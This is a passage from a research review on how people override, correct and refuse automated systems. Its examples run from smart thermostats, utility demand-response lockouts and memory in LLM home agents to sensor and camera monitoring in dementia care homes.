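People who normally used a hub tended to check it first, then open the maker's app, then go to the device. Half of those surveyed restarted the device, 36% restarted or reconnected its internet connection, and only 12% contacted technical support. One interviewee checked the app to make sure the heating had come on "rather than just trust it". Another said an app sometimes listed a device as offline while it was running, so they had to turn the device off and on by hand.

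Hubs also omit some features of the device makers' own apps. One participant could see the thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home. Another pointed out that the Philips Hue app has a button that makes a bulb blink so the owner can identify it, and that Google's app had no such button. This matters more in a home with many devices. A participant with nearly 50 devices relied on a hub but struggled to remember their names, and a user needs a lamp's name to tell a voice assistant to turn it off.

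People seldom chose physical controls first. They turned to them because these controls depended on fewer things that could fail and still worked when the internet connection failed. Most of the problems in the study involved devices that did not do what their owners had asked, so the study explains why people want a switch on the device but provides little evidence of how often they use one to stop or reverse an action they never requested.

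Where a control is located also affects which overrides each person can use. One participant said that his wife couldn't change a routine he had added in the app for his Tapo devices. If the routine turns off a lamp she is using, she may be able to turn it back on at the lamp, but she can't pause or disable the routine. A guest is in the same position. To give everyone more than a momentary override, a household needs a pause button in the room as well as one in the app.

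An ordinary wall switch can be a poor control for a smart bulb. Many smart bulbs need constant power, so turning one off at the switch also disconnects it from the app. The next person to open the app can't turn the bulb on and may conclude that it is broken. A switch that sends the bulb a command instead of cutting its power avoids this.

### Overrides in offices

Office workers share their controls and usually have no say in choosing them. *Genie* (2016), a 21-month study of thermostats in office buildings, includes a survey and interviews about the controls on the wall. Of the participants, 74% knew they could adjust the temperature with the slider, but only 36% knew about the override button for nights and weekends.

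Even workers who know their controls may lack the one they need. Suppose an automated blind comes down and blocks the view several times a day. If workers can only raise it by hand each time or turn off the automatic mode, many will probably turn the mode off. A button that kept the blind up for two hours would let them keep the automatic mode for the rest of the day.

*Genie* also shows that a log can count equipment faults as overrides. Some thermostats recorded frequent changes in the middle of the night, and one recorded an impossible jump of 12°F (about 7°C). The system had logged these as changes made by people, but the thermostats were faulty, so the researchers excluded them.

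### How often people override a utility

The largest collections of override data come from demand-response events, when a utility remotely changes customers' thermostats to relieve the power grid. On a hot afternoon, it might raise the setpoint by a few degrees so that air conditioners run less. Customers enrol in advance, usually for a payment, and most programmes let them change the temperature back.

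Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021) analysed 6,389 North American thermostats from the summer of 2019 in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*. A typical event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. But *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports a rate of 35%. Both analyses used records that ecobee owners had donated for research, so the brand of thermostat can't explain the difference.

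Override rates may depend partly on which households and events are studied. Longer events give people more time to get uncomfortable. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot programme in Massachusetts in which about 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event, and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. Sarran and colleagues found that people who often changed their thermostats on ordinary days were also more likely to override an event. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) reports that earlier overrides helped to predict later ones in about 5,000 US households.

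Researchers also differ on what counts as an override. Sarran and colleagues looked for people who interrupted an event. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, included people who changed the setpoint beforehand. Customers often learn of an event a day ahead, and some lower the temperature before it starts, which weakens the event's effect without interrupting it. The definition in California's thermostat standard, reproduced in Energy Code Ace's *JA5.5 Terminology*, covers both refusing to respond to the utility's signal and changing the thermostat's programmed response.

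The denominator can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a utility holds ten events for 100 households, and people override on 129 of the 1,000 occasions when they could, a rate of 12.9%. If the same households override every time, 13 of them could account for the total. If the overrides are spread out, all 100 households could have overridden at least once. One analyst could then truthfully report that 13% of customers override an event on average, and another that every customer has overridden at least one. And if nobody was home on 400 of the 1,000 occasions, the rate among occupied homes is 129 out of 600, or 21.5%.

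Someone comparing two programmes therefore needs the number of events, their length, the share of homes that were occupied, and the rule for counting an override. Tomat and colleagues add that some programmes make events mandatory. Those programmes have no overrides, even when customers are uncomfortable.

### How soon people react, and why

Kane and Sharma also measured how long people wait before they correct a temperature. They concentrated on about 1,400 homes with a single occupant to avoid mixing the habits of several people. People who moved the setpoint by 2°F (about 1°C) typically did so around 30 minutes after the previous change, compared with only about 15 minutes for a move of 8°F (about 4°C).

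*Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a Northeastern University dissertation, gives the same two times as medians, but describes them as responses to thermostat changes of 8°F and 2°F. In the original analysis, the degrees measure how far the person moved the setting, not how far the system had moved it beforehand. The times therefore don't show that a utility has 30 minutes before customers object to a 2°F change. The data also contained too few demand-response events to analyse, and in more than half of the cases people were changing a temperature they had chosen themselves.

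Under the dissertation's thermal frustration theory, discomfort builds up until people act. Simpler theories are that people act once the temperature leaves their comfort zone, or after a certain delay. In the most basic form of thermal frustration theory, accumulated discomfort is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm or too cold, multiplied by the number of minutes. A person who tolerates 60 degree-minutes would put up with a room that is 2°F too warm for 30 minutes, but would act after seven and a half minutes if it were 8°F too warm. The logs show a smaller difference, which isn't surprising because rooms take time to warm up and the size of a correction is only a rough guide to how uncomfortable someone was.

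The theory has mixed support. On data from 634 thermostats, a version fitted to each household was better than the two alternatives at ranking moments by how likely a change was. When the researcher scored the three on yes-or-no predictions, they did about equally well.

If discomfort accumulates, people will often want a control well after the system has acted. A phone notice with a "cancel" button that lasts five minutes would disappear before most of them felt too hot. The button should stay available for as long as the action continues.

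People adjust thermostats for reasons besides discomfort. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2024), by Pathak, Kang and colleagues, studied 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts. Residents received a very short phone survey when somebody adjusted the thermostat, and also at random times. It asked what they had changed in the past hour, including windows, fans and clothing, and why. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot, too cold or otherwise uncomfortable. Nearly half involved something else, at least in part, such as the weather outside (36 answers), another person (19) or a routine (18), and only one mentioned money.

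One participant's reason was simply "Wife", and another expected complaints from the rest of the household. So whoever presses the button may be acting for someone who can't reach it or doesn't feel entitled to press it. The survey doesn't show how common this is when a utility has changed the temperature, because it included no demand-response events, took place in mild autumn weather, and mixed thermostat changes with other actions. But a thermostat prompt of "too hot or too cold?" after an override will clearly miss some reasons.

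### What free overriding costs

Overrides protect the people in the house, but they can work against the system's purpose. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein found in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* that roughly 15% of participants left a typical event early, which halved the reduction in electricity used for cooling. In the last hour, participants used more electricity than they would have without the programme. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, which covers 403 households, puts the change from savings to extra use at 160 minutes.

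A minority can do this much damage because an air conditioner has to work harder to cool a house that has already heated up. Sarran and colleagues estimated a smaller loss, roughly similar in size to their override rate. The difference may come from the programmes or the methods, but the length of the event clearly matters. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav modelled California's power system in *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023) and found that overrides made little difference to the value of one-hour events, but could cut the programme's contribution to a reliable supply by 60% when events lasted three or four hours.

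Overrides may also undo savings that a household wants for itself. In a Californian trial, organisers offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat to some of 1,385 volunteer households, chosen at random. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues' working paper *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022, revised November 2024) found no detectable energy saving over 18 months. It estimated that electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.7%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. An earlier draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), reported that the data rule out savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas. The trial contradicts the gas prediction but can't exclude the small saving predicted for electricity.

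Brandon and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the way people used the thermostats. Households programmed sensible schedules, with typical temperatures close to what the US Department of Energy recommends, but overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to get more heating or cooling. Overriding was easy because people could change the temperature from a phone without getting out of bed.

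That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because it didn't randomly assign how much households overrode their thermostats. Comparisons between households give it only partial support. Those that overrode less than the median did not use significantly less gas than homes without smart thermostats. The tenth that overrode most used about 32% more, but large families or people who were home all day might have both overridden more and needed more heat.

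Calling these overrides a failure of the people is also odd, because they were mostly changing schedules they had written themselves, perhaps after guessing wrongly how warm they would want to be. The thermostats did what their owners wanted and failed only to save energy, which had been the argument for subsidising them.

An automated system that is easy to override can still produce savings if few people feel its unwelcome actions. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) randomly encouraged households to turn on a feature that cut air conditioning during the afternoon hours when electricity cost most. The feature reduced air conditioning use in those hours, and customers seldom overrode it. The indoor temperature rose above what people preferred mainly in homes where someone was usually in during the day.

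### When Xcel Energy locked the thermostats

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy suspended the override for about 22,000 customers in its AC Rewards programme, who could not change their thermostats for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with heavy use of air conditioning. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's house, found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an "energy emergency".

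Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), a figure also reported in KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022). An air conditioner set to 79°F should run continuously in a house that hot, so either those thermostats were set higher or the cooling couldn't keep up. An operator who remotely changes thousands of thermostats at once may not notice which houses are overheating.

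Xcel normally let customers override its thermostat restrictions but had reserved the power to prevent this in an energy emergency, as the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) explains. "It's a voluntary program," said Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president. Customers had received $100 for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards, and Romine said they had agreed to give up some control in return. The company also had a good reason to act, since a blackout would have cut off the air conditioning of people who had never joined.

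Romine's reply shows that customers were free to refuse when they enrolled, but not that they knew what they were accepting. Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out, and he had always been able to override such messages before. Xcel had not used the lock once in the programme's six years. People can easily forget a term that they accepted years ago and have never seen in use, even if they read it.

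Customers also could not change their minds in time. Someone who discovered the lock at four in the afternoon needed a cooler house that afternoon, so leaving the programme the next day would not have helped. An off switch can stop an unwanted heater, but it can't start a locked air conditioner. One person's enrolment covered everyone in the house, including children and visitors who had not agreed to it and received none of the money.

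Enrolment was voluntary, but that doesn't justify the lock for everyone it affected. A utility that wants this power could ask customers for it separately from ordinary events, pay them separately for it, and remind them of it every summer. It could also release the lock automatically when a house passes a certain temperature, and give people for whom heat is dangerous a way to release it within minutes.

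Utilities can also ask customers to adjust their own thermostats. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked Colorado customers to set theirs to 78°F or higher. A request leaves the decision with each household, but the utility can't be sure how many will comply.

Sacramento's municipal utility expects some customers to override its thermostat adjustments, and plans for this. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, describes a programme with more than 30,000 participants in early 2026, all of whom can override at any time. Events, when the utility adjusts thermostats to reduce demand, last up to four hours, with no more than 15 in a summer. In some events, the utility starts different groups of homes at different times, so that a new group begins saving electricity as people in earlier groups drop out. In 2025, it also tried shorter events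 for customers whose savings had run out early in the past. The reduction in demand became steadier from year to year.

Staggering works best when a utility can prepare, but a power plant may fail without warning. A company that still wants a lockout for such failures could hold a ten-minute practice lockout every June, when the weather is mild. Customers who object could then leave the programme before the first heatwave.

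## Making corrections last

Someone who turns the heating down has corrected the temperature for that evening. If the thermostat learns, they have also given it training data, which its software can treat as an exception or as a new preference. The reason may be a fever, a visitor, a high bill or a lasting dislike of warm bedrooms, but the thermostat records the same event each time, a change from 21°C to 18°C at 7 pm.

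If the software learns from a one-time change, such as turning down the heat for a visitor, it will keep the house cold long after the visitor has left. If it ignores a lasting preference, the person has to make the same correction every night.

### What Nest owners taught their thermostats

Yang and Newman found both mistakes in their study of the Nest thermostat. They interviewed 23 people from 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The Nest took about a week to build a schedule from a household's adjustments and then kept revising it. The manufacturer did not disclose how the thermostat did this.

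In February, one man said his Nest seemed to understand what temperature he liked, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His family had turned the temperature down during a visit from his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, and the thermostat made the lower temperature part of its daily schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant had the opposite problem and called the Nest "arrogant" for not keeping to 75°F (24°C) for even one evening.

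Cleaning up the schedule could cause new problems. One software designer adjusted his thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun, and ended up with a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Later he deleted the temporary changes that the thermostat had stored, and it stopped learning from him. He never found out why and assumed it was probably his fault.

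Participants could not tell which of their actions the thermostat was learning from, so they made up theories. The developer who walked past his sensor every hour was trying to influence a feature he had already turned off. Another man thought the away feature had stopped working because his family had told the thermostat too often that they were home. Months later, he decided the thermostat was just in a bad place for detecting movement.

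Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning worked badly. These proportions may not hold for other households, because the main participants were mostly technically skilled men, nine of whom designed or developed software. If they couldn't work out what their thermostats were learning, less technical owners would probably struggle too. The researchers interviewed only the main participant in 15 households, so the study provides little evidence about people who live with a thermostat that someone else has taught.

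Yang and Newman doubted that more sensors would solve the problem, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They proposed three remedies:

- Exception flagging: the system learns from ordinary adjustments, but people can mark the ones it should ignore.
- Incidental intelligibility: people get short explanations in passing, for example while changing the temperature.
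- Constrained engagement: the system occasionally asks for considered input, such as whether guests are coming, and otherwise demands little attention.

They acknowledged that people may not know at the time whether an adjustment is an exception. The man with the visiting daughter would have known, but someone who turns up the heating on the first cold night of October may not. It is unclear when the system should ask again.

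### Three cool evenings

A simple invented learner shows what an exception button can do. It is only an illustration and not the Nest's method. Suppose that each override moves the learned target 30% of the way towards the temperature the person chose:

new target = old target + 0.3 × (chosen temperature − old target)

The target starts at 21°C, and a visitor prefers 18°C for three evenings.

| Target after each evening | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
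|---|---|---|---|
| Every override counts | 20.1°C | 19.47°C | 19.03°C |
| Someone presses "just for today" each time | 21°C | 21°C | 21°C |
| Someone forgets the button on Wednesday | 21°C | 21°C | 20.1°C |

The room reaches 18°C every evening in all three cases, so nobody notices the difference until the visitor has gone. In the first case, the resident then has to set the thermostat back to 21°C on four evenings before the target is within half a degree of where it started.

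A slower learner would do less damage. If each override moved the target by 10% of the gap, the target would still be 20.19°C after the visit. But a resident who really preferred 18°C would need 18 overrides to bring the target within half a degree of 18°C, compared with six at the faster rate. No single rate suits both situations, because the numbers don't include the reason for the override.

The "just for today" button supplies part of that reason, but it can also hide a lasting change. If someone presses it every evening for a month, the system learns nothing. After a week or so, it could ask once whether to make the change permanent.

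If residents disagree about the temperature, neither the button nor a better rate can settle it. If one resident's corrections to 18°C alternate with another's to 22°C, the target ends up swinging between about 19.6°C and 20.4°C, which neither of them chose. If the resident who prefers 22°C gives up or doesn't have the app, the target falls towards 18°C. The system should instead show the residents that their corrections conflict and let them agree on a temperature.

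Google now describes a more cautious rule for Nest thermostats. After about a week, they learn only from at least two similar changes, so someone who changes the temperature one evening because of a fever shouldn't alter the schedule. But similar changes on a Monday and a Tuesday alter the schedule for every weekday, so a daughter who stays from Monday to Wednesday could still change the temperature on Thursdays and Fridays too.

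Owners of the newest model can also stop it from changing the schedule at all, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. But Google explains elsewhere that turning learning off leaves the existing schedule in place, so an owner who does this to get rid of an unwanted setting also has to edit the schedule.

### An exception button in 30 homes

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) tested a button of this kind on SmartThermo, the thermostat with the "Save & Learn" label. The study was part of ORCHID, a British research project. For four weeks in early 2015, 30 households heated their homes with SmartThermo while a simulated energy price changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household started with £100 and kept whatever it did not spend on heating.

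The researchers gave each household one of three versions, assigning them in rotation.

| Version | What happens when someone changes the temperature |
|---|---|
| Manual | The setting changes, and nothing is learned |
| Direct learning | The learned preference changes, and the house heats to the new learned temperature |
| Indirect learning | The house heats to the chosen temperature for an hour, then returns to a learned temperature that takes the change into account |

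All three versions also had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour and had no effect on learning. Households pressed it an average of 17.5 times with the manual version, 14.2 times with indirect learning and 7.3 times with direct learning. As the designers had intended, some people used it on cold mornings instead of changing their long-term settings.

One woman also pressed the exception button when the price fell to 5p. This showed a preference about price, which her thermostat was designed to learn, but pressing the button kept it out of the data. People will use an exception button for its immediate effect on the room, and may not think about how it affects the system's learning.

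Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the versions in how people used them, the temperatures people set or the money they saved. However, each version was tested in ten homes, and the homes varied in insulation and the households' habits, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Interviews in 26 of the homes suggested that people with indirect learning were more likely to misunderstand what SmartThermo learned. It learned only how temperature preferences varied with price, but some people thought it was learning the times of day at which they changed the heating. Two computer science PhD students with indirect learning made this mistake, while an antiques dealer with direct learning described the system correctly. With direct learning, people saw the learned temperature change, sometimes only after several presses. With indirect learning, the display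 showed the temperature they had asked for, which made overriding simpler but hid what the system learned from the override.

Understanding the system did not stop it from making mistakes. The antiques dealer sometimes came home to an overheated house because the software responded only to price. She could have corrected it by moving the sliders that set a temperature for each price band, but moving them also erased everything the thermostat had learned from her.

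### Asking before changing the schedule

A system can avoid guessing what an override means by proposing a new schedule and waiting for approval. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of this approach in Virginia in the summer of 2014. The system, ThermoCoach, used sensors to learn when people were usually home. After six weeks, it emailed each household its current schedule and three alternatives, with predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and the likely effect on comfort. People could activate one with a click, edit it first or ignore the email.

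All 36 homes in the study had Nest thermostats. One group programmed them by hand, another used the Nest's automatic features, and a third programmed them by hand and received the ThermoCoach email. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that only programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group that used the automatic features. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Before the email, 15 homes across the three groups had kept the same temperature around the clock. The six that received proposals all added energy-saving periods, and none of the other nine did.

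Asking people first also let them add information the sensors had missed. About 70% of the households had pets, but ThermoCoach treated a home with only animals in it as empty. One household changed the proposed daytime temperature to protect its fish. A woman who was having hot flushes rejected a warmer bedroom.

However, approving a schedule didn't help people correct it later. A participant whom Yang and colleagues call Liz accepted one that let the house warm up to 83°F (28°C). Whenever she saw that number on the thermostat, she turned the temperature down, but she never thought to check the schedule. She found out what she had approved only in the final interview. Her thermostat didn't learn from her repeated overrides, unlike the one in the visiting daughter's family, which learned too readily.

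Liz suggested that the system email people who keep overriding a schedule and offer them a better one. This is a good use for the override log. A message such as "You have turned this down on four of the last five afternoons. Change the schedule?" would arrive when there was evidence of a problem, and most households would seldom get one. The system should also confirm that an approved change has taken effect. In one home, an error prevented the new schedule from starting, and nobody noticed until the end of the study.

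The trial tested only one email, in one summer, on well-educated households that mostly wanted to save energy. It can't show whether people would keep considering such proposals as their attention declined over the following months.

### Teaching the system on purpose

People could also train a system deliberately, before it starts acting. In *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents* (Sieger, Hermann and colleagues, 2022), 30 people each spent about an hour in a laboratory flat in Germany. They did three everyday activities, such as reading or making tea, and used an app to record when each began and ended. The researchers said that the home would match these labels to its sensor readings. When participants repeated an activity without the app, the light came on.

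Afterwards, participants rated their understanding of AI at 5.2 out of 7, up from 4.3, and its controllability at 5.3, up from 4.7. But the home had learned nothing, because the motion sensors were fake and a researcher had switched on the light. The experiment shows that people can feel more in control without gaining any control. Sieger and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this effect to win trust in a questionable system.

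It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the training, because there was no comparison group and participants had also heard an explanation and seen a demonstration. Their rating of smart homes' controllability hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. Several asked how they would control the home once it had learned their activities, a question the training did not address.

In an online study by the same group, 303 people watched videos of two ways to teach a smart home. They rated telling the home whether it had acted correctly as slightly more controllable (3.86 out of 5) than labelling their own activities (3.66). This is encouraging for systems that learn from overrides, since an override already tells the system that something was wrong, but the participants only imagined teaching the home.

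### Correcting what an agent remembers

Home agents built on language models can store preferences as ordinary sentences. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) gives the example "The user prefers the AC set to 21 degrees at bedtime". A resident can read and correct that sentence much more easily than a number inside a thermostat, if they know it exists. In tests, the agent used its memory tools 15 times when the request did not mention memory.

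The agent still has to distinguish exceptions from preferences. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) does this by giving more weight to recent habits than to single events. When someone makes a vague request, such as "movie night", the system looks up as many as ten similar past requests and checks which devices the person wanted on. More similar and more recent requests count for more, and each request's weight halves in about a week.

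Suppose a lamp was on for the same request every evening for a week, then off for three evenings because of a visitor. AdaHome's formula gives a 59% chance that the lamp should be on the next evening, which falls to 48% after a fourth evening off. A three-evening visit would therefore leave the habit in place, but a four-evening visit could reverse it.

Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 30 scripted sequences of eight requests. After a temporary change, it returned to the original preference 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a system that retrieved past preferences and added them to the model's instructions. When the change was permanent, AdaHome always adapted, after 2.6 requests on average. These are good results for a small model running on a cheap computer, but the test covered only whether devices were on or off. The scripted changes were also clearly temporary or permanent, while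 people in real households may not know which kind they are making.

Even an explicit instruction to remember or forget something can fail. In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from anonymised records of people using a home assistant made by Midea, a Chinese appliance company. The best general-purpose model they tried, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly handled 83% of the requests that should have added or deleted a memory, 78% of those that depended on a stored memory, and 74% of those in which it should have left memory alone. It scored 79% overall, but 68% on longer histories, which averaged 11 days.

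At 83%, about one request in six to remember or forget something goes wrong, though newer models would probably do better. A person who has just told the assistant to forget a habit has little reason to check that it did. Guo and colleagues also trained a smaller model that increased the share of tasks completed by 1.34% in a month-long live trial. They report that it made fewer memory errors too, but don't say how many.

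Much of the evidence on how people want to correct an AI system's memories comes from studies of chatbots. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) asked a companion chatbot for something iced to cool down, but it followed a stored preference and reminded them not to have anything cold. In a home, a resident's request for a warmer room tonight should override a stored preference for cool rooms without necessarily erasing it.

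A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to block certain memories for a while and reactivate them later. With this feature, the family with the visiting daughter could pause "prefers 21°C in the evening" until she left, then resume it without teaching the system their habits again. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating temporary states from recurring preferences, and separating what people have said from what the system has inferred. In a shared home, each entry should also show whose preference it is, so that one resident's correction doesn't silently replace another's.

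Deleting a memory may not remove everything the agent can use. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes stored facts that users can see from those that may stay hidden, and notes that many commercial assistants also draw on past conversations. Most of the assistants it lists have memory on by default. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports that users often misunderstand what deleting data does. If a home agent has turned a preference into a schedule, the schedule will also keep running after the user deletes the preference.

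An owner can check a deletion by repeating the situation that used to trigger the behaviour. In one task in *SMH-Bench*, the words "Time to sleep" should make the agent recall that the user likes 50% humidity and no indicator light. Someone who has deleted that preference can say the words again. If the humidity still goes to 50%, the agent has kept a copy or a separate routine is still running.

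## Care homes, hospital wards and consulting rooms

To correct what a home agent remembers, a person has to find the entry, recognise that it is wrong and check later that the change has worked. Many residents of dementia care homes cannot do any of this. They may not know there is a sensor under the mattress that alerts a care worker down the corridor when it detects movement. Residents can rarely switch the sensor off themselves.

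Mistakes can also do more harm in care than in an ordinary home. A motion sensor that misses someone may leave them in the dark for a moment, but a bed sensor that does so may leave them on the floor with a broken hip until morning. An ambient scribe that leaves out an allergy can mislead every doctor who later reads the record. These dangers are a good reason to monitor people, but staff can also use them to justify keeping a sensor that a resident dislikes.

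### Who decides when a resident can't

In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. People lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it or communicating a choice. A woman who can no longer manage her money may therefore be able to decide whether she wants a camera in her bedroom. Making an unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks the capacity to decide.

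If she can't decide, her daughter can decide for her only with legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. If nobody has that authority, the people responsible for the woman's care must act in her best interests. They have to consider what she used to want, what she seems to want now, and whether something less restrictive would work.

In *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2017) describe how three homes in north-west England made these decisions. In 2014, one researcher spent 175 hours observing daily life in the homes and interviewed 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents. Each home had bed sensors or pressure mats that alerted staff when someone got up.

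Senior managers had the final say on who got a sensor, but the homes differed in how they reached the decision. At Conifer Gardens (a pseudonym), staff recorded each decision, and managers removed devices from people who no longer needed them. One resident kept refusing a pressure mat even though she had injured herself falling out of bed. The deputy manager said that "people are entitled to make a bad choice," and the managers accepted her refusal for as long as she was able to decide.

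At Sycamore Lane, the owner made more of the decisions, and they weren't documented in the residents' care records. Staff there had different ideas about which residents had bed sensors. A care worker who doesn't know about a sensor can't explain it to the resident or notice that the resident wants it removed.

Explaining the technology could be hard even when residents were able to discuss it. Conifer Gardens kept its main doors locked, but when an occupational therapist there told residents that a location-tracking fob would give them more independence, they replied that they could already go wherever they wanted. They would have had to understand that they weren't free to leave before they could see the point of the fob.

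The three residents who gave interviews didn't seem to mind being monitored. One thought it was important for staff to know where he was. Another was much more annoyed by a fellow resident who kept wandering into his room than by staff who came in response to a sensor. But only these three of the nine residents in the study could hold a conversation about the technology, so their views are weak evidence of what people with more severe dementia think.

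Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’* how the observer checked whether residents were willing to take part in his research. He first asked someone who knew the resident, usually a relative, whether the resident would object. He then learned how the resident showed contentment or distress and watched for those signs each time they met, so a resident could refuse without words on any day. The procedure covered only the research, but a home could also use it for sensors such as pressure mats.

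### Alarms that the whole building hears

Staff in all three homes often set off alarms by accident while helping residents. They tended to forget about the equipment because they were concentrating on the person, and a pressure mat reacts to anyone who steps on it.

Every alert went to all the wall units or pagers in the building. Staff generally preferred this to local alerts because it made them aware of possible incidents elsewhere, but it multiplied the number of alarms each received. Suppose a home has four wings and 20 residents who each set off two alarms a night. Each worker would get 40 alarms instead of only the ten or so from her own wing.

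The observer frequently saw staff take no action when an alarm sounded. When he asked why, they said they knew whose alarm was likely to go off. "If they're not in their room then you wouldn't bother looking," one nurse said. This is sensible as long as the nurse's information is up to date, but a resident she last saw in the lounge may have gone back to bed. The managers recognised the risk of complacency. Some senior staff also avoided carrying pagers by leaving the batteries flat or claiming the pagers were broken, which disabled part of the system without the residents' knowledge.

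Conifer Gardens had previously tried the location fobs, which produced more false alarms than staff could manage. Residents took the fobs off and went elsewhere, so the system gave the wrong location. When residents went out with relatives, staff panicked because they thought someone had left alone. One woman grew so used to her fob that she became very anxious when she went out without it, so staff took out its batteries or gave her a dummy. The deputy manager thought the system caused more trouble than having no system.

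Devices that monitor residents can also monitor the people who look after them. At Heather Grove, managers put sensors on bedroom doors to record whether night staff made their checks, and apparently kept this from the staff at first. Even after everyone knew, the deputy manager looked through the data before the night shift handed over. At Sycamore Lane, a resident's activity tracker prompted rumours that managers were using it to catch lazy staff. Hall and colleagues point out that care workers can't leave a monitored room to protect their own privacy, because they have to go wherever a resident needs them.

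### Night cameras in Sweden

A camera can show why a bed alarm has gone off. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson, 2023) covers three nursing homes in a small Swedish municipality, where 44 of about 50 residents had a night camera in their room. Most residents had cognitive impairments. The homes offered cameras to people they thought would benefit, and obtained written consent before installing them.

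The researchers interviewed 16 staff members in late 2019, about six months after the cameras arrived. Before then, staff had usually woken residents at least three times a night by going in to check on them. When several alarms sounded at once, a worker could now see that one resident's blanket had slipped while another was getting out of bed, and run to the second. Staff thought residents slept better and needed fewer sedatives. Their accounts are plausible, but the researchers did not interview residents or measure sleep or medication.

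The homes also logged who had looked at which camera and when. Each viewing ended after a few minutes and could be extended by only 30 seconds. These safeguards are useful, but the log protects residents only if someone outside the night shift reads it.

The residents' written consent may not have been well informed, because the staff themselves had trouble understanding the cameras. They received two or three hours of training, then waited months before they could use it. At first, some staff believed the cameras were filming all the time. One worker had seen a speaker symbol on the screen but still didn't know whether the cameras transmitted sound, so she couldn't have given a resident a reliable answer.

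Staff also found they had to start each camera by hand early in the night shift or it wouldn't work that night. Some cameras connected so slowly that it was quicker to run to the room. Even a working camera couldn't show that someone had vomited or soiled the bed. Staff still had to go in to use their other senses, or to comfort someone who was anxious.

One worker knew of someone who had hung a cap over a camera because they felt watched, which she found "a bit sad". Covering the camera was a clearer refusal than many people in these homes could have put into words. It should also outweigh earlier signed consent, since a person with dementia may have forgotten signing. Emilsson and colleagues therefore recommend assessing each person continuously.

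### Tenants who refused, and tenants who gave in

Almost nine in ten of the Swedish residents had a camera. In six American apartment buildings for older people on low incomes, by contrast, 98% of the residents offered a sensor system declined it, according to *Selling Passive Monitoring to Manage Risk in Independent Living*. The system, QuietCare, had a temperature sensor and sensors on the refrigerator and the bedroom, bathroom and front doors. If it detected an unusual lack of movement, a call centre phoned the resident, then the family, and sometimes an ambulance.

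The two groups aren't directly comparable. The American tenants lived independently and had to pay $5 to $15 a month, while the Swedish homes had selected residents they thought would benefit. But the tenants could also refuse more easily. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* describes much higher barriers to refusing in nursing homes, which are more likely to put sensors in every room or to monitor everyone who doesn't opt out. Someone who objects may struggle to find another home.

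Some of the few tenants who accepted QuietCare, a sensor-based monitoring system, did so reluctantly. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019) draws on interviews with 41 tenants, relatives and staff. None of the more than 200 Russian-born residents in the buildings had signed up, and social workers said these residents wanted help from a person. Some Chinese and Korean tenants agreed mainly to please the social worker who recommended it. "I think they accept it because I promoted it," one social worker said.

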